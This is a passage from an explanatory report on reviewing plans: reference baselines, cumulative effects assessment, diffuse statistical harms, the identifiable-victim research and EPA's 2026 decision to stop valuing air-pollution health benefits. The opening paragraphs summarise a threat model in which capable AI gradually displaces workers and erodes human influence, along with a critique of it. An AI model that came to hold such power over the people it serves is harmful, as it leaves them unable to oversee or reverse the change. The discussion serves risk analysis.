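*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route in more detail, in which capable AI becomes widely used, displaces workers, and leaves those without paid work unable to afford what they need to live. Because no single system or event causes the harm, the paper places much of the remedy in how societies integrate AI and support the people it displaces.

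The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios, including a related one by Kasirzadeh, assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment would cut the spending that pays for AI, and voters might restrict the technology while they still could. Sceptics can also argue that people with loyal, capable AI systems would use them to notice the loss and resist it. That would help only if the people losing influence controlled such systems and could act together, which competition makes harder.

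This mechanism is only a possibility, and we have no agreed measure of human influence to test it at the scale of a society. A reviewer can test something close to it within one organisation. Suppose the port authority lets an AI system recommend berth bookings, later lets it make the small ones, and finally lets it make them all. Each proposal saves money and changes little. The reviewer will see the whole change by asking how many bookings a person decided before the first proposal and how many staff could still take over today.

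### Is any past baseline arbitrary?

One objection is that nobody can say which past date is the right one. The port's opponents might measure from before the refinery or from before the town. Climate scientists use baselines that range from the preindustrial period to the last 30 years, and Moore and colleagues call the choice inherently ambiguous. An old landscape isn't necessarily natural, either. *Recovering what?*, by Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill, cites a survey in which 75% of visitors to England's Peak District named the "naturalness" of its heather moorland as a key reason for coming, though people made that landscape by grazing, burning and cutting.

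The objection is right that a reference date cannot show which state of the world is best, but the date only needs to provide a fixed point for measuring change, like the base year of a price index. Statisticians could pick another base year without changing the rate of inflation between 2010 and 2020. Using today's state as the baseline also means choosing a date, and next year's planner will replace it with a later one.

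The choice of baseline can still mislead, because an advocate may pick a year when eelgrass was unusually abundant or scarce. A reviewer can limit this by fixing the date before she sees the figures and by checking whether a second date would change her conclusion. For institutions, a natural baseline is often the last time someone with authority openly decided what the level should be. For the permit office, that is the year when legislators funded 10,000 checks, and for the O-rings, it is the original design. Some limits don't depend on a date. For example, if the fish need 400 hectares of eelgrass, that limit applies regardless of how much the bay had in 1950.

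### Fixing a date and a trigger

The reviewer first chooses the reference date and writes down why. She then asks the planner to report the total change from conditions at that date, alongside the usual comparison with the future without the plan. For the port, the planner can do this in one sentence: "The bay had 1,000 hectares of eelgrass before the refinery and has 500 now, and we expect 420 without the port and 380 with it; the fish need at least 400."

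Finally, she sets the level that requires a new decision, and does so before anyone has a reason to argue about it. If legislators had told the permit office to come back when checks fell below 75% of the original number, it would have returned after three years, whereas a rule triggered only by a fall of more than 15% in a single year would never have brought it back. The trigger needs a monitoring plan, or nobody will know when the figure crosses it.

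Reaching the trigger should not automatically reverse the change. Fewer checks may be sensible if fraud has become rare, and legislators may decide that 7,000 are enough. But the people whose work has crossed the limit shouldn't be the ones who move it, as they were with the O-rings. Every later report should also keep the original reference date. If each decision resets the baseline, accepting a 25% loss three times will leave 42% of the original number, while each report will show only a 25% loss.

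## Adding a plan's effects to those of other projects

*The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a 1966 essay by the economist Alfred Kahn, centres on the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. The railway had been the only way in and out of the city that was reliable in all weathers, but the airline and the bus company took much of its traffic when conditions were good. Eventually fares no longer covered the cost of the passenger trains, and the railway withdrew them. Each traveller had decided only how to make one trip, and no single trip could affect whether the trains kept running. Together these decisions closed the service, although nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted that.

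To test whether such a loss is a mistake, Kahn proposed asking how much each resident would pledge every year to keep the trains. Suppose the service loses $200,000 a year and 20,000 people would each pay $15 on top of their usual fares to have a dependable way out of town in a snowstorm. The service is worth $300,000 more to them than they pay, but the railway collects none of that because people buy tickets only for the trips they take. If they would pledge only $5 each, closing the service would be right. Kahn believed the people of Ithaca would have pledged enough, but his only evidence was introspection.

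In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied the idea to environmental damage. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970, though nobody had planned it. People converted hundreds of small tracts, one decision at a time. Odum thought the public might well have chosen to keep the marshes if anyone had asked them.

Unlike train journeys, many of these decisions go through a permit office, so somebody could add up their effects. But no single office handles them all. The White House handbook cites a report that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect just one mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Cumulative effects assessment is a procedure for adding up these effects before anyone approves the next project.

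### How an assessment works

American guidelines first used the term "cumulative effects" in 1973, according to *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, a guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment. The association condenses the procedure for assessing these effects into six steps. The 1997 handbook from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, has eleven.

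The assessor begins by choosing what to protect, such as a fishery, a river's water quality or the character of a neighbourhood. A cumulative assessment of the port expansion estimates how much damage the eelgrass can take and identifies who else is causing it, whereas an ordinary assessment estimates only the damage the port will do. The Council advises assessors to "count what counts" instead of covering a long list superficially. But it warns that an agency whose project has only a minor effect on wetlands should not decide by itself that wetlands are unimportant. The agency should consider the concerns of the agencies that regulate wetlands, the region's past losses and the other proposals in the area.

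Next the assessor draws boundaries around the resource to be protected rather than around the project. The Council's method is to map the area the project will affect, list the resources in it, and find out how far each one extends beyond that area. The right area for a river may be the whole watershed, and for a migratory bird it may include the breeding grounds, the route and the wintering areas. Boundaries can also be too wide. The port would destroy 8% of the bay's present eelgrass, but if the whole coast has 10,000 hectares, a planner could truthfully report a loss of 0.4%. That figure would mislead the reader if the bay's young fish cannot use eelgrass 200 kilometres away.

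The assessment also needs a boundary in time. Silt from the port's dredging might cloud the water for five years, at a level too low to harm the eelgrass by itself. If construction of the ferry terminal starts in the fourth year, silt from both projects could block enough light to kill the eelgrass. An assessor who stopped counting effects when the port's own effect became insignificant would miss this.

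The assessor then lists past, present and expected actions that affect the same thing, regardless of who carries them out or how close they are to the project. In one of the Council's examples, a company wants to build a power plant upstream of a place where trout spawn. The assessor should include an existing mine and some planned logging, because both affect the spawning area, but can leave out nearby farmland because its sediment enters the river further downstream.

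To find expected projects near NorthMet, a proposed mine in Minnesota, the Minnesota Department of Natural Resources and two federal agencies searched local land-use plans, current permit applications, and approved but unbuilt projects. Such a search is sensible, but it finds only activities that need someone's permission. Nelson and Shirley (2022) argue that thinking about cumulative effects can reveal harm from wide-ranging activities that are typically unregulated. In the port's bay, such harm might come from fertiliser that washes off lawns and from weekend sailors' anchors.

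If one project would kill 25% of a river's trout and another would kill 10%, the two might kill 35% between them, but the Council points out that the total could also be higher or lower. It would be lower if the second project killed 10% of the trout that survived the first. The first would leave 75 of every 100 trout and the second would kill 7.5 of those, a total loss of 32.5%. The total would be higher if one kind of damage made the other worse. For example, hydroelectric turbines kill some fish outright, and the dead and stunned fish attract predators that eat others. Heated water and nutrients can together cause a bloom of algae that removes more oxygen from a river than the two would separately.

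*Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Noble, 2010) describes other effects, where each addition appears harmless until the total reaches a threshold, after which change is rapid. An assessor therefore needs to know how the fish respond to losing eelgrass, as well as how many hectares have gone.

Finally, the assessor compares the total with a limit. American air-quality rules, as the Council described them in 1997, set maximum concentrations for pollutants. Anyone checking whether a new source would breach these limits had to model existing sources up to 50 kilometres away, and the official inventory also listed plants that had permits but had not opened and plants still waiting for a permit. Few other resources have such a clear limit. Where there isn't one, the Council suggests using history (a watershed that has lost half its wetlands may be close to losing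 its capacity to absorb floods) or the goals a region has set for itself. If the data are too thin to predict a total, IAIA still considers it worthwhile to establish the direction of the trend.

Either the port or the ferry terminal alone would leave more eelgrass in the bay than the fish need, but the two together would leave 20 hectares too little. The size of the shortfall doesn't determine which project should be changed or refused. The two developers could redesign their projects to save the 20 hectares between them, or the authorities could refuse the port because the ferry terminal got its permission first. If a summary reports only "a significant cumulative effect", the decision-maker won't learn from it that she has this choice.

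### Sixty projects and one wetland

A simple calculation shows what happens when nobody does the addition. Suppose a region has 10,000 hectares of wetland and a rule that lets officials ignore any loss of 1% or less. Sixty developers apply one after another, and each project removes exactly 1% of the wetland that remains. After *n* projects the region has

wetland left = 10,000 × 0.99ⁿ hectares

| Projects approved | Wetland left | Taken by the latest project |
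|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 ha | 100 ha |
| 20 | 8,179 ha | 83 ha |
| 40 | 6,690 ha | 68 ha |
| 60 | 5,472 ha | 55 ha |

The officials apply the rule correctly every time, all sixty projects pass, and only about 55% of the wetland is left. As with the permit office's fraud checks, each loss is smaller than the last, because each project takes 1% of what remains. If each took 1% of the original wetland, only 40% would remain. Losing 4,528 hectares might be justified if the sixty projects included hospitals and flood defences, but nobody has weighed the total loss against what the region gained.

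If legislators had instead limited the total loss by requiring that 80% of the original wetland remain, officials could have approved 22 projects but would have had to refuse the 23rd, which would have left 79.4%. The 23rd developer could reasonably complain, because her project is no worse than the first. Such a limit protects the wetland, but it allows the earliest applicants to do most of the permitted damage, even for projects of little value.

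Assessing one application at a time also encourages developers to split up their projects. A developer who wants to destroy nearly 5% of a wetland can submit five applications for 1% each. The American system tried to prevent this by requiring agencies to assess related actions together. For example, the Council on Environmental Quality explained that if an airport extended its runway to carry more passengers, the assessment also had to cover the larger terminal and the new access roads. That rule stops one developer from dividing up a project, but it doesn't address the combined effects of projects by sixty separate developers.

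### What the assessments contain

Agencies have had decades to learn the procedure, but many still omit information that readers need to check their work. Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States*, studied the Bureau of Land Management, a large federal agency. They read documents from lawsuits and appeals that ended between 2010 and 2020, and environmental analyses for decisions made before 2020 in Alaska and Colorado. These analyses often considered cumulative effects but rarely included the citations, methods and scope that official policy recommended.

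An unsupported sentence about cumulative effects is nearly useless to a reviewer. "Cumulative effects on fish would be minor" could summarise ten years of surveys, or it could mean that nobody looked, as with the striped bass at Westway. The reviewer can't tell which without knowing the area, the period and the other projects considered.

Court challenges may help explain the pattern. Rutherford and colleagues found that challenges over cumulative effects focused on cases where the analysis was missing. An agency that wants to avoid losing in court therefore has a strong reason to include some analysis, but a weaker reason to make it good. The study did not test why officials wrote what they did, so this is only a plausible explanation.

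Analyses of air quality were consistently more detailed than those of other resources. Air quality has numerical limits and an existing inventory of polluters, which probably make it easier to analyze. This suggests that the other analyses are weaker partly because they lack similar tools. The US Geological Survey is trying to supply them. Its *Developing a step-by-step process for assessing cumulative effects* describes a project with the Bureau to write a standard procedure, with worked examples for different kinds of proposal.

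Climate change is the clearest case of many small contributions adding up, and land managers often left it out. Whipple, Carter and colleagues found in *Climate consideration in environmental effects analyses on federal public lands* that 37% of the environmental assessments they studied considered how the proposed action might affect the climate. Some of the others may not have needed to, since some proposals would produce hardly any emissions.

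The studies by Rutherford and Whipple and their colleagues measured what the documents contained. Neither shows how often predictions about cumulative effects proved correct, which is what a reviewer would most like to know.

Even when a summary includes an assessment of cumulative effects, it can reduce the assessment to its conclusion. The public summary for the NorthMet mine reported that there would be "few cumulative effects" once the developers had applied the proposed mitigation and adjusted their management as they learned more. It listed slight increases in the flow of two rivers and no significant change in the sulphate in one of them, though the sulphate result depended on engineering controls. To judge that conclusion, a reader would need to know how much sulphate would reach the river if the controls worked half as well as planned, and whether other projects in the same watershed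 depended on the same spare capacity.

### Whether the analysis changes decisions

Better assessments would matter little if officials ignored them. *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* (2026) examines this question through six major American infrastructure and resource projects from 1962 to 2025. It considers what would probably have happened to each project if officials had looked only at direct effects. It draws on impact statements, court opinions, decisions about comparable projects, and what happened afterwards.

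In all six cases, the direct effects resembled those of projects that had received federal approval. In five, authorities denied, cancelled or substantially restricted the project on the basis of the cumulative analysis. The harms at issue were contamination across a watershed, development that a project would attract, greenhouse gas emissions over a project's life cycle, and ecological changes that reinforced one another. The sixth project went ahead without a cumulative analysis and was followed by damage across a river basin, which later required extremely expensive restoration.

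The evidence is stronger for cases where a legal document cited the cumulative findings than for those where the link is inferred. The study concludes that the analysis was necessary to restrain these projects but not enough by itself.

Six cases may be too few to justify the word "necessary." The projects were contested, and determined opponents who lacked one argument might have won with another. The sixth project was built without an assessment, but officials could have read one and gone ahead anyway, just as the Army Corps approved Westway after receiving the fish study.

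The study also covers only contested projects whose cumulative effects were much larger than their direct ones, where the analysis is most likely to make a difference. It therefore cannot show how often an assessment changes the outcome for an ordinary, uncontested road or gas well. Finding out would require a sample of routine projects, including those where officials did the analysis and it changed nothing. Stopping a project also has disadvantages, so a count of denials and cancellations does not show whether the country was better off. Still, the six cases are good evidence that the analysis can expose a large harm that a list of direct effects would miss.

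The dispute over the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried crude from Canada's oil sands to American refineries, shows how large the gap can be. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, reports that the direct emissions, from building the pipeline and pumping the oil, were tiny by comparison with those from extracting, refining and burning it. The State Department's 2014 impact statement put the life-cycle total at about 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. A federal court later ordered the department to assess the pipeline together with another one, the Alberta Clipper. (US agencies have had far more freedom to leave such effects out since 2025, when the Supreme Court narrowed the scope of review and the government repealed the regulations that defined cumulative effects.)

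But the pipeline would have added less than the full 147 million tonnes to the world's emissions, because some of the oil might have travelled by rail instead and some would have replaced other oil. The statement estimated that oil-sands crude causes about 17% more emissions per barrel than the average crude used in the United States. If every barrel had replaced an average one, the increase would have been about 21 million tonnes a year. Adding up everything connected to a project can therefore overstate its effect as badly as counting only the pumps would understate it. A decision-maker needs to know how much new production the pipeline would cause, which the State Department did study.

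### Why single-project reviews miss the total

Canada has required cumulative effects assessment in federal reviews since 1995, and Noble uses Canadian cases to explain why the requirement so often fails. One reason is that many small projects never get a full review. When he wrote, about 99% of the country's federal assessments were screenings, the most basic kind. Officials judged each proposal separately and found significant harm unlikely.

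In south-west Saskatchewan, a 1,940-square-kilometre area of native prairie and sand dunes contained about 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails, or about 1.5 kilometres for every square kilometre of land. Only five proposals there had gone through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the effects would not be significant, and none discussed cumulative effects.

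The province also approved the widening of about 110 kilometres of highway in 2007 without an environmental assessment, on the condition that the builders follow guidelines for protecting wetlands. A later study found more than 120 wetlands wholly or partly inside the construction zone, covering about 50 hectares. It also found 458 wetlands covering 1,115 hectares within 500 metres of the road, which it considered at risk from the road and from other changes the road would bring, such as farmers draining more land into the new ditches. The area at risk is about 22 times the area inside the construction zone, though wetlands at risk may survive. Officials approved the road without estimating either area.

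A plan's small share of the damage is no reason to leave the total out of its summary, though it is a good reason to ask the developer for only a small contribution to the remedy. Proponents often argue that their share is too small to matter. Refusing one of the sixty wetland projects would indeed save only 1% of the remaining wetland, and it seems unfair to blame one developer for what fifty-nine others do. But all sixty can make the same argument, so an official who accepts it once has no consistent reason to reject it later. Later losses can also matter more than earlier ones. Noble points out that another disturbance can be very harmful in a region that has already had many. For example, losing 40 hectares of eelgrass is a minor matter when the bay has 1,000 but a serious one when it has 420.

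Even a conscientious developer may not be able to work out the combined effects of its project and others. Cardinal River Coals, which had to assess cumulative effects for its Cheviot coal mine in Alberta, objected that many of the pressures on the region had nothing to do with the mine and that it could not get essential information about other land uses. There was no formal system for collecting this information, so the company depended on the goodwill of other firms. Those firms had little to gain from helping, and a rival may have good commercial reasons to keep its plans private.

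Incentives make this worse, because the developer pays for the assessment to get approval and so has reason to study its own share of the damage and show how it will reduce it. Noble quotes two researchers who suggest that assessments of this quality "may be doing more harm than good". A poor assessment can be worse than an obvious gap because it lets a decision-maker believe that someone has checked.

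### Assessing a region before its projects

As a remedy, Noble proposes that a government or regional authority study the whole region first. He helped develop a Canadian framework for this, called regional strategic environmental assessment. The authority examines how the region has changed, compares several possible futures with different amounts and kinds of development, and chooses one. It can then set limits or targets to guide the review of each later project.

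For the port's bay, the authority would establish that developers can take at most 100 of the remaining 500 hectares of eelgrass. It could decide how to divide those 100 hectares before anyone applied, perhaps reserving some for projects with large public benefits. The port's planners would no longer have to guess what the ferry company intended, and their summary could state how much of the allowance the port would use. Setting the limit in advance would also address the complaint of the 23rd wetland developer, who would have known from the start that the supply was limited.

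The findings on the Bureau of Land Management give this idea some support. Rutherford and colleagues found that broad analyses covering larger areas included methods, citations and scope more often than the site-specific analyses that relied on them. Better documents do not guarantee better decisions, though, and Noble describes the obstacles. Regional studies are often one-off exercises, and their writers rarely have the authority to carry out the recommendations. Agencies with different mandates have to cooperate. Assessors who look at a whole landscape can also overlook serious damage in one small place. A government that wants development can set generous limits, and every later project will then pass by citing them.

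The science is also still developing. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned a review that led to the National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2025). Many members of the planning committee came from public health, a field concerned with people who face several pollutants and other pressures at once. The volume records workshops and the opinions of their participants, so it is not an endorsement by the Academies of a particular method or of regional assessment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports in *We (Still) Have the Science on Cumulative Impacts* that the Trump administration cancelled the project before the final editing.

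Most reviewers will have to judge a plan without a regional study. They can still ask the permit office for a list of every approval since the reference date that affected the same resource, and every pending application. For the eelgrass, the list might have a dozen entries, each with the hectares lost. Reviewers can then add the planner's own figure and compare the total with the limit. If the office cannot produce the list, nobody is keeping count, and reviewers should give little weight to any claim in the summary that the cumulative effects are minor.

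## Counting small harms spread over many people

A permit office can add up lost eelgrass because each loss is large enough to measure. Some harms are too small to detect in any one person. Suppose a plan lets power stations burn a dirtier fuel, which raises the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 200 million people. The expected number of deaths is

200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 200 a year

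Nobody will ever learn who the 200 were. If about 2 million of these people die in an ordinary year, chance alone typically moves the total up or down by about 1,400, so 200 extra deaths would not stand out in the national figures. Doctors would record slightly more heart attacks and strokes. Each of the 200 is a statistical victim, a person analysts expect the plan to harm but nobody can name in advance.

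The total is only as accurate as the risk estimate. Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million risk directly, so analysts often measure the harm at higher doses and assume that it shrinks in proportion at lower ones. If the pollutant is harmless below some dose, the true total could be zero. The same calculation applies to benefits. A plan that cuts the risk by one in a million for 200 million people saves 200 of them, though they won't know that the plan saved them.

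### What the value of a statistical life measures

To compare 200 deaths with the cost of preventing them, economists use the value of a statistical life. They start from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, which they work out from surveys, from the higher wages in dangerous jobs and from purchases such as safer cars. Then

value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ reduction in risk

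Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, give an example in which people will pay $10 on average to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The value of preventing one death is then $1 million, because that is what 100,000 such people would together pay for a change that should prevent one.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a much higher figure, $12.8 million in 2022 dollars, in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024). This is the average from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991. At that value, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth $12.80 to each person and $2.56 billion to 200 million people. Cleaner fuel would be worth buying if it cost $1 billion a year, but not if it cost $5 billion and had no other benefits.

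The name misleads people into thinking that economists have priced a human being. The figure describes what people pay for small changes in risk, and it does not imply that anyone would accept $12.8 million in exchange for being killed. It has real weaknesses, though. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and poorer people pay less for safety because they have less money, which is no reason to protect them less. EPA reduces the second problem by applying one average to everybody. (The total still conceals who bears the risk and who gets the benefit.)

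### Named victims and statistical ones

In a 1968 essay that helped to found this method, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted two appeals for money. In one, a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and strangers mail in a huge number of small donations. In the other, hospitals will deteriorate and a few more people will die preventable deaths unless the state raises a tax, and hardly anyone is moved.

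Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four possible causes. A named victim is more vivid, her danger is certain instead of probable, she is already in trouble when people decide whether to help, and she is the whole group at risk, so saving her saves everyone in it. To separate identity from vividness, Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people to help house a needy family without describing it. They told some people that a charity's choice of family "has been" made and others that it "will be" made. People gave more when the charity had already chosen.

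The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In the first, the researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each for a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.17.

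The researchers had told half of the participants about the effect before asking for money. Telling them cut donations to Rokia to $1.36 but left donations to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26. In a later experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations from $2.38 to $1.43. If these results held generally, careful thought would make a reviewer less generous to the named victim without making her care more about the others.

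Maier and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the finding that people donate more when the victim is named, and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, naming the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Maier's team also reanalysed 41 results from earlier experiments, found signs that researchers had published mainly positive results, and estimated that the average effect was close to zero.

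Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 American participants. Each read about either one or eight sick children whose treatment would cost $500,000, with or without names, ages and pictures, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the identifying details nor the number of children had a detectable effect on the amount. The $5 limit may have hidden some variation, since many people chose the maximum, but the sample was large enough to detect an effect far smaller than the original one.

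The advice that a summary needs a named victim to make readers care therefore rests on weak evidence. But the same experiment points to a different problem, which is that participants offered about as much to save one child as to save eight, although the same $500,000 would have saved eight times as many lives.

Researchers call this insensitivity to scale. In a survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil-covered ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. But the researchers also told respondents that the birds made up well under 1%, under 1% and about 2% of the population, and someone who cares about the species' survival could reasonably treat all three as small.

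People may respond to proportions in the same way when the victims are human. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues re-examined a 1997 finding that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. Later researchers cite their work as a reason to be cautious about this effect too. If the effect is real, it particularly disadvantages victims of diffuse harm, because 200 deaths among 200 million people are a tiny proportion.

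Diffuse harms would be easy to overlook even if everyone handled numbers perfectly. A man who has a heart attack cannot prove that a particular power station caused it, so he does not sue, complain at the public hearing or call a newspaper. The reviewer will hear about the harm only if somebody multiplies the small risk to each person by the number of people exposed.

### Whether small harms add up morally

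Multiplying a small harm by the number of people it affects assumes that many tiny harms matter as much as their total suggests. Derek Parfit defended a version of this assumption in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a thought experiment. Each of a thousand torturers used to cause one victim severe pain by turning a dial a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but the victims suffer as much as before. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if nobody can perceive its effect alone.

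Shelly Kagan (2011) tried to reach a similar conclusion from expected value alone. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th triggers another order. A shopper who doesn't know how many others have bought has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected result of her purchase is one death. Kagan thought the torturers' case works the same way. The victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, so his report must change at some turn of the dial, and each torturer risks being the one who changes it.

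Julia Nefsky (2011) replied that there may be no such turn. "In more pain" could be vague in the way "bald" is, where no single hair makes the difference. If so, no torturer has any chance of crossing the line, and the expected-value sum has no harm to include. Others have pointed out that real supply chains have slack, so a shopper's expected effect on the number of chickens may be well below one.

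This dispute matters less to someone reviewing the dirtier fuel than to the sixty wetland developers, each of whom wants to know what her own project changes. The fuel plan causes all 200 deaths by itself, and death is a perceptible harm; only each person's chance of it is small. A reviewer can therefore count the 200 deaths without deciding whether Kagan or Nefsky is right.

T. M. Scanlon raised a more troubling objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, an accident at a television station leaves a technician, Jones, receiving painful electric shocks. Saving him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should save Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

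The port's commuters show why this is attractive. Together they lose about 6,700 hours a day, or nearly 1.7 million hours over 250 working days. An 80-year life lasts about 700,000 hours, so the delay adds up to more than two lifetimes every year. Few people would say the port is therefore as bad as one that kills two dockers a year.

On the other side, Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that we already trade lives for convenience. A much lower speed limit would prevent some crash deaths, but most of us accept those deaths to get home sooner. A defender of Scanlon can answer that every driver accepts a small risk for her own benefit, which is different from sacrificing Jones for other people's entertainment.

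That answer makes it unclear what Scanlon's approach implies for statistical victims. If we compare complaints before anyone knows who will die, each person can object only to a one-in-a-million risk, which a $20 saving on her electricity bill might outweigh, so the approach can permit the fuel plan. If we compare them afterwards, the 200 people who die have the strongest complaint anyone could have, and the approach can condemn it. A summary can't settle this, but it can put expected deaths, illnesses and lost minutes on separate lines before combining them, so that a reader who rejects one kind of trade-off can still use the figures.

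### Why the law ignores trifles

Courts have an old maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, or "the law does not concern itself with trifles." This is practical because a trial over a lost dollar costs far more than a dollar. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a federal appeals court allowed agencies to exempt trivial cases from a rule when regulating them would achieve little or nothing, unless the statute was too rigid to allow it.

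The maxim is risky when an agency asks only whether the harm to one person is a trifle. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the Food and Drug Administration wanted to allow two cosmetic dyes. It estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 9 million for one dye and 1 in 19 billion for the other. The court agreed that both risks were trivial, but held that the statute banned any dye that causes cancer.

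If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had run those risks, the first dye would have caused up to 27 cancers over their lifetimes, while the second would have had about a 1-in-80 chance of causing even one. It seems sensible to ignore the second dye's risk, and it may be sensible to ignore the first's if that dye is useful enough, but whoever decides should first see the estimate of up to 27 cancers. A threshold for total harm, alongside one for the risk to each person, would distinguish the two cases.

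### EPA's decision on fine particles and ozone

In January 2026, EPA removed the largest diffuse harm, air pollution from fine particles and ozone, from many of its calculations. Fine particles, less than 2.5 micrometres across, lodge deep in the lungs and raise the risk of death from heart and lung disease. Ground-level ozone also damages the lungs. For decades, EPA had estimated how many deaths and illnesses a rule would prevent by reducing these pollutants and had put a dollar value on the total.

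The change appeared on 12 January in the analysis for a rule on new gas turbines, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes the rule as a routine one that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to review every eight years. But the new wording will go into every proposal from EPA's air office, according to an internal email reported in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

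EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) argues that the old figures gave the public a "false sense of precision". Analysts are unsure how many deaths a given concentration causes, how to value them, and whether the harm continues at low concentrations. EPA objects especially to using one national dollar value for each ton of pollution, because a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than one released in a desert. As the air gets cleaner, more of the claimed benefit comes from places that already meet national standards, where EPA considers the evidence weaker. EPA will keep reporting tons of pollution, but will not put a dollar value on the benefits until it trusts the models.

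Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reply that uncertainty calls for a range. EPA's software already produces one, and federal guidance asks agencies for the full spread of possible results as well as a central estimate. National air standards are policy choices, they add, and studies continue to find deaths below them. They also object that EPA still publishes the costs to industry, which are uncertain too, with only a few lines about how wrong they might be. (Hubbell led the team that built the software, so he is defending his own work, though several scientific panels have reviewed the methods.)

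EPA's complaint has some merit for the turbine rule. The 2024 analysis had no value per ton for turbines, so it used one from industrial boilers. In tests, such shortcuts came within 30% of full air-quality models in four cases and within 60% in a fifth, but they were less accurate for nitrogen oxides, the pollutant this rule limits. Errors of that size could easily change whether the rule looks worthwhile.

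Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* puts the estimated net benefit of EPA's 2024 standard for fine particles, or soot, at $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, against costs of $590 million. Even at the lower figure, the costs would exceed the benefits only if EPA had overstated the benefits nearly fortyfold. Uncertainty about benefits may justify withholding a verdict on one rule, but it is a poor reason to stop valuing the benefits of every rule.

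### The summary with and without the figure

EPA put a monetary value on the turbine rule's health effects when it proposed the rule in 2024, but not when it issued the final version, which left decision-makers without that information. Because the final rule is weaker, the totals for the two versions are not comparable, but the kinds of entries are.

| Entry, 2025–2032 | Proposal, 2024 | Final rule, 2026 |
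|---|---|---|
| Health benefits | $195 million and $674 million | No value given |
| Harm from side effects, such as extra ammonia | $88.4 million and $169 million | No value given |
| Effect on industry's costs | $166 million more | $33.8 million to $87.0 million less |
| Net benefit | −$58.7 million and $340 million | No value given |

The paired figures in the 2024 column come from different health studies, and EPA warned readers not to treat them as the ends of a range. EPA's short public summary put the proposal's net benefit at "up to $340 million" without mentioning that the other estimate was negative, meaning the proposal would do more harm than good. The summary is a better example of false precision than the table, and EPA could have avoided the problem by printing both numbers.

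The 2026 column shows only a saving. The analysis does describe the illnesses that the pollutants cause, and it gives the change in nitrogen oxides in tons. Depending on how many large turbines companies build under a newly relaxed limit, total nitrogen oxide emissions over 2027–2032 could fall by as much as 765 tons or rise by as much as 220 tons, an increase whose size few readers could judge.

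The 2024 analysis allows a rough estimate. It valued a cut of about 8,800 tons at $195 million or $674 million, or roughly $22,000 or $77,000 a ton. At the higher value, the final rule's effect on health ranges from a gain of $59 million to a loss of $17 million, before counting any harm from extra ammonia. The gain would exceed the $34 million that industry saves in the same scenario, while the loss would offset about a fifth of the $87 million saved in the other. The savings also include thirty years of cheaper fuel, whereas the tonnage stops in 2032. EPA now distrusts these values per ton, and they may be badly wrong, but they suggest that the health effect EPA left out could be about as important as the savings it published.

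It is less certain whether the change will alter any rule. An EPA spokesperson told Axios that declining to put a value on health effects does not mean ignoring them. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the air office under George W. Bush, said that in recent years EPA had used the figures mostly to win support for its rules, and he doubted that dropping them would change any outcome. Environmental groups disagree. A petition published by the Environmental Defense Fund calls the failure to quantify health benefits unlawful and arbitrary.

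A federal appeals court upheld the soot standard in June 2026, according to King's *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (2026). Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review that ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026). Hubbell told Axios that dropping the dollar figures does not directly affect whether such standards are legal, but makes it harder to tell the public what the standards do.

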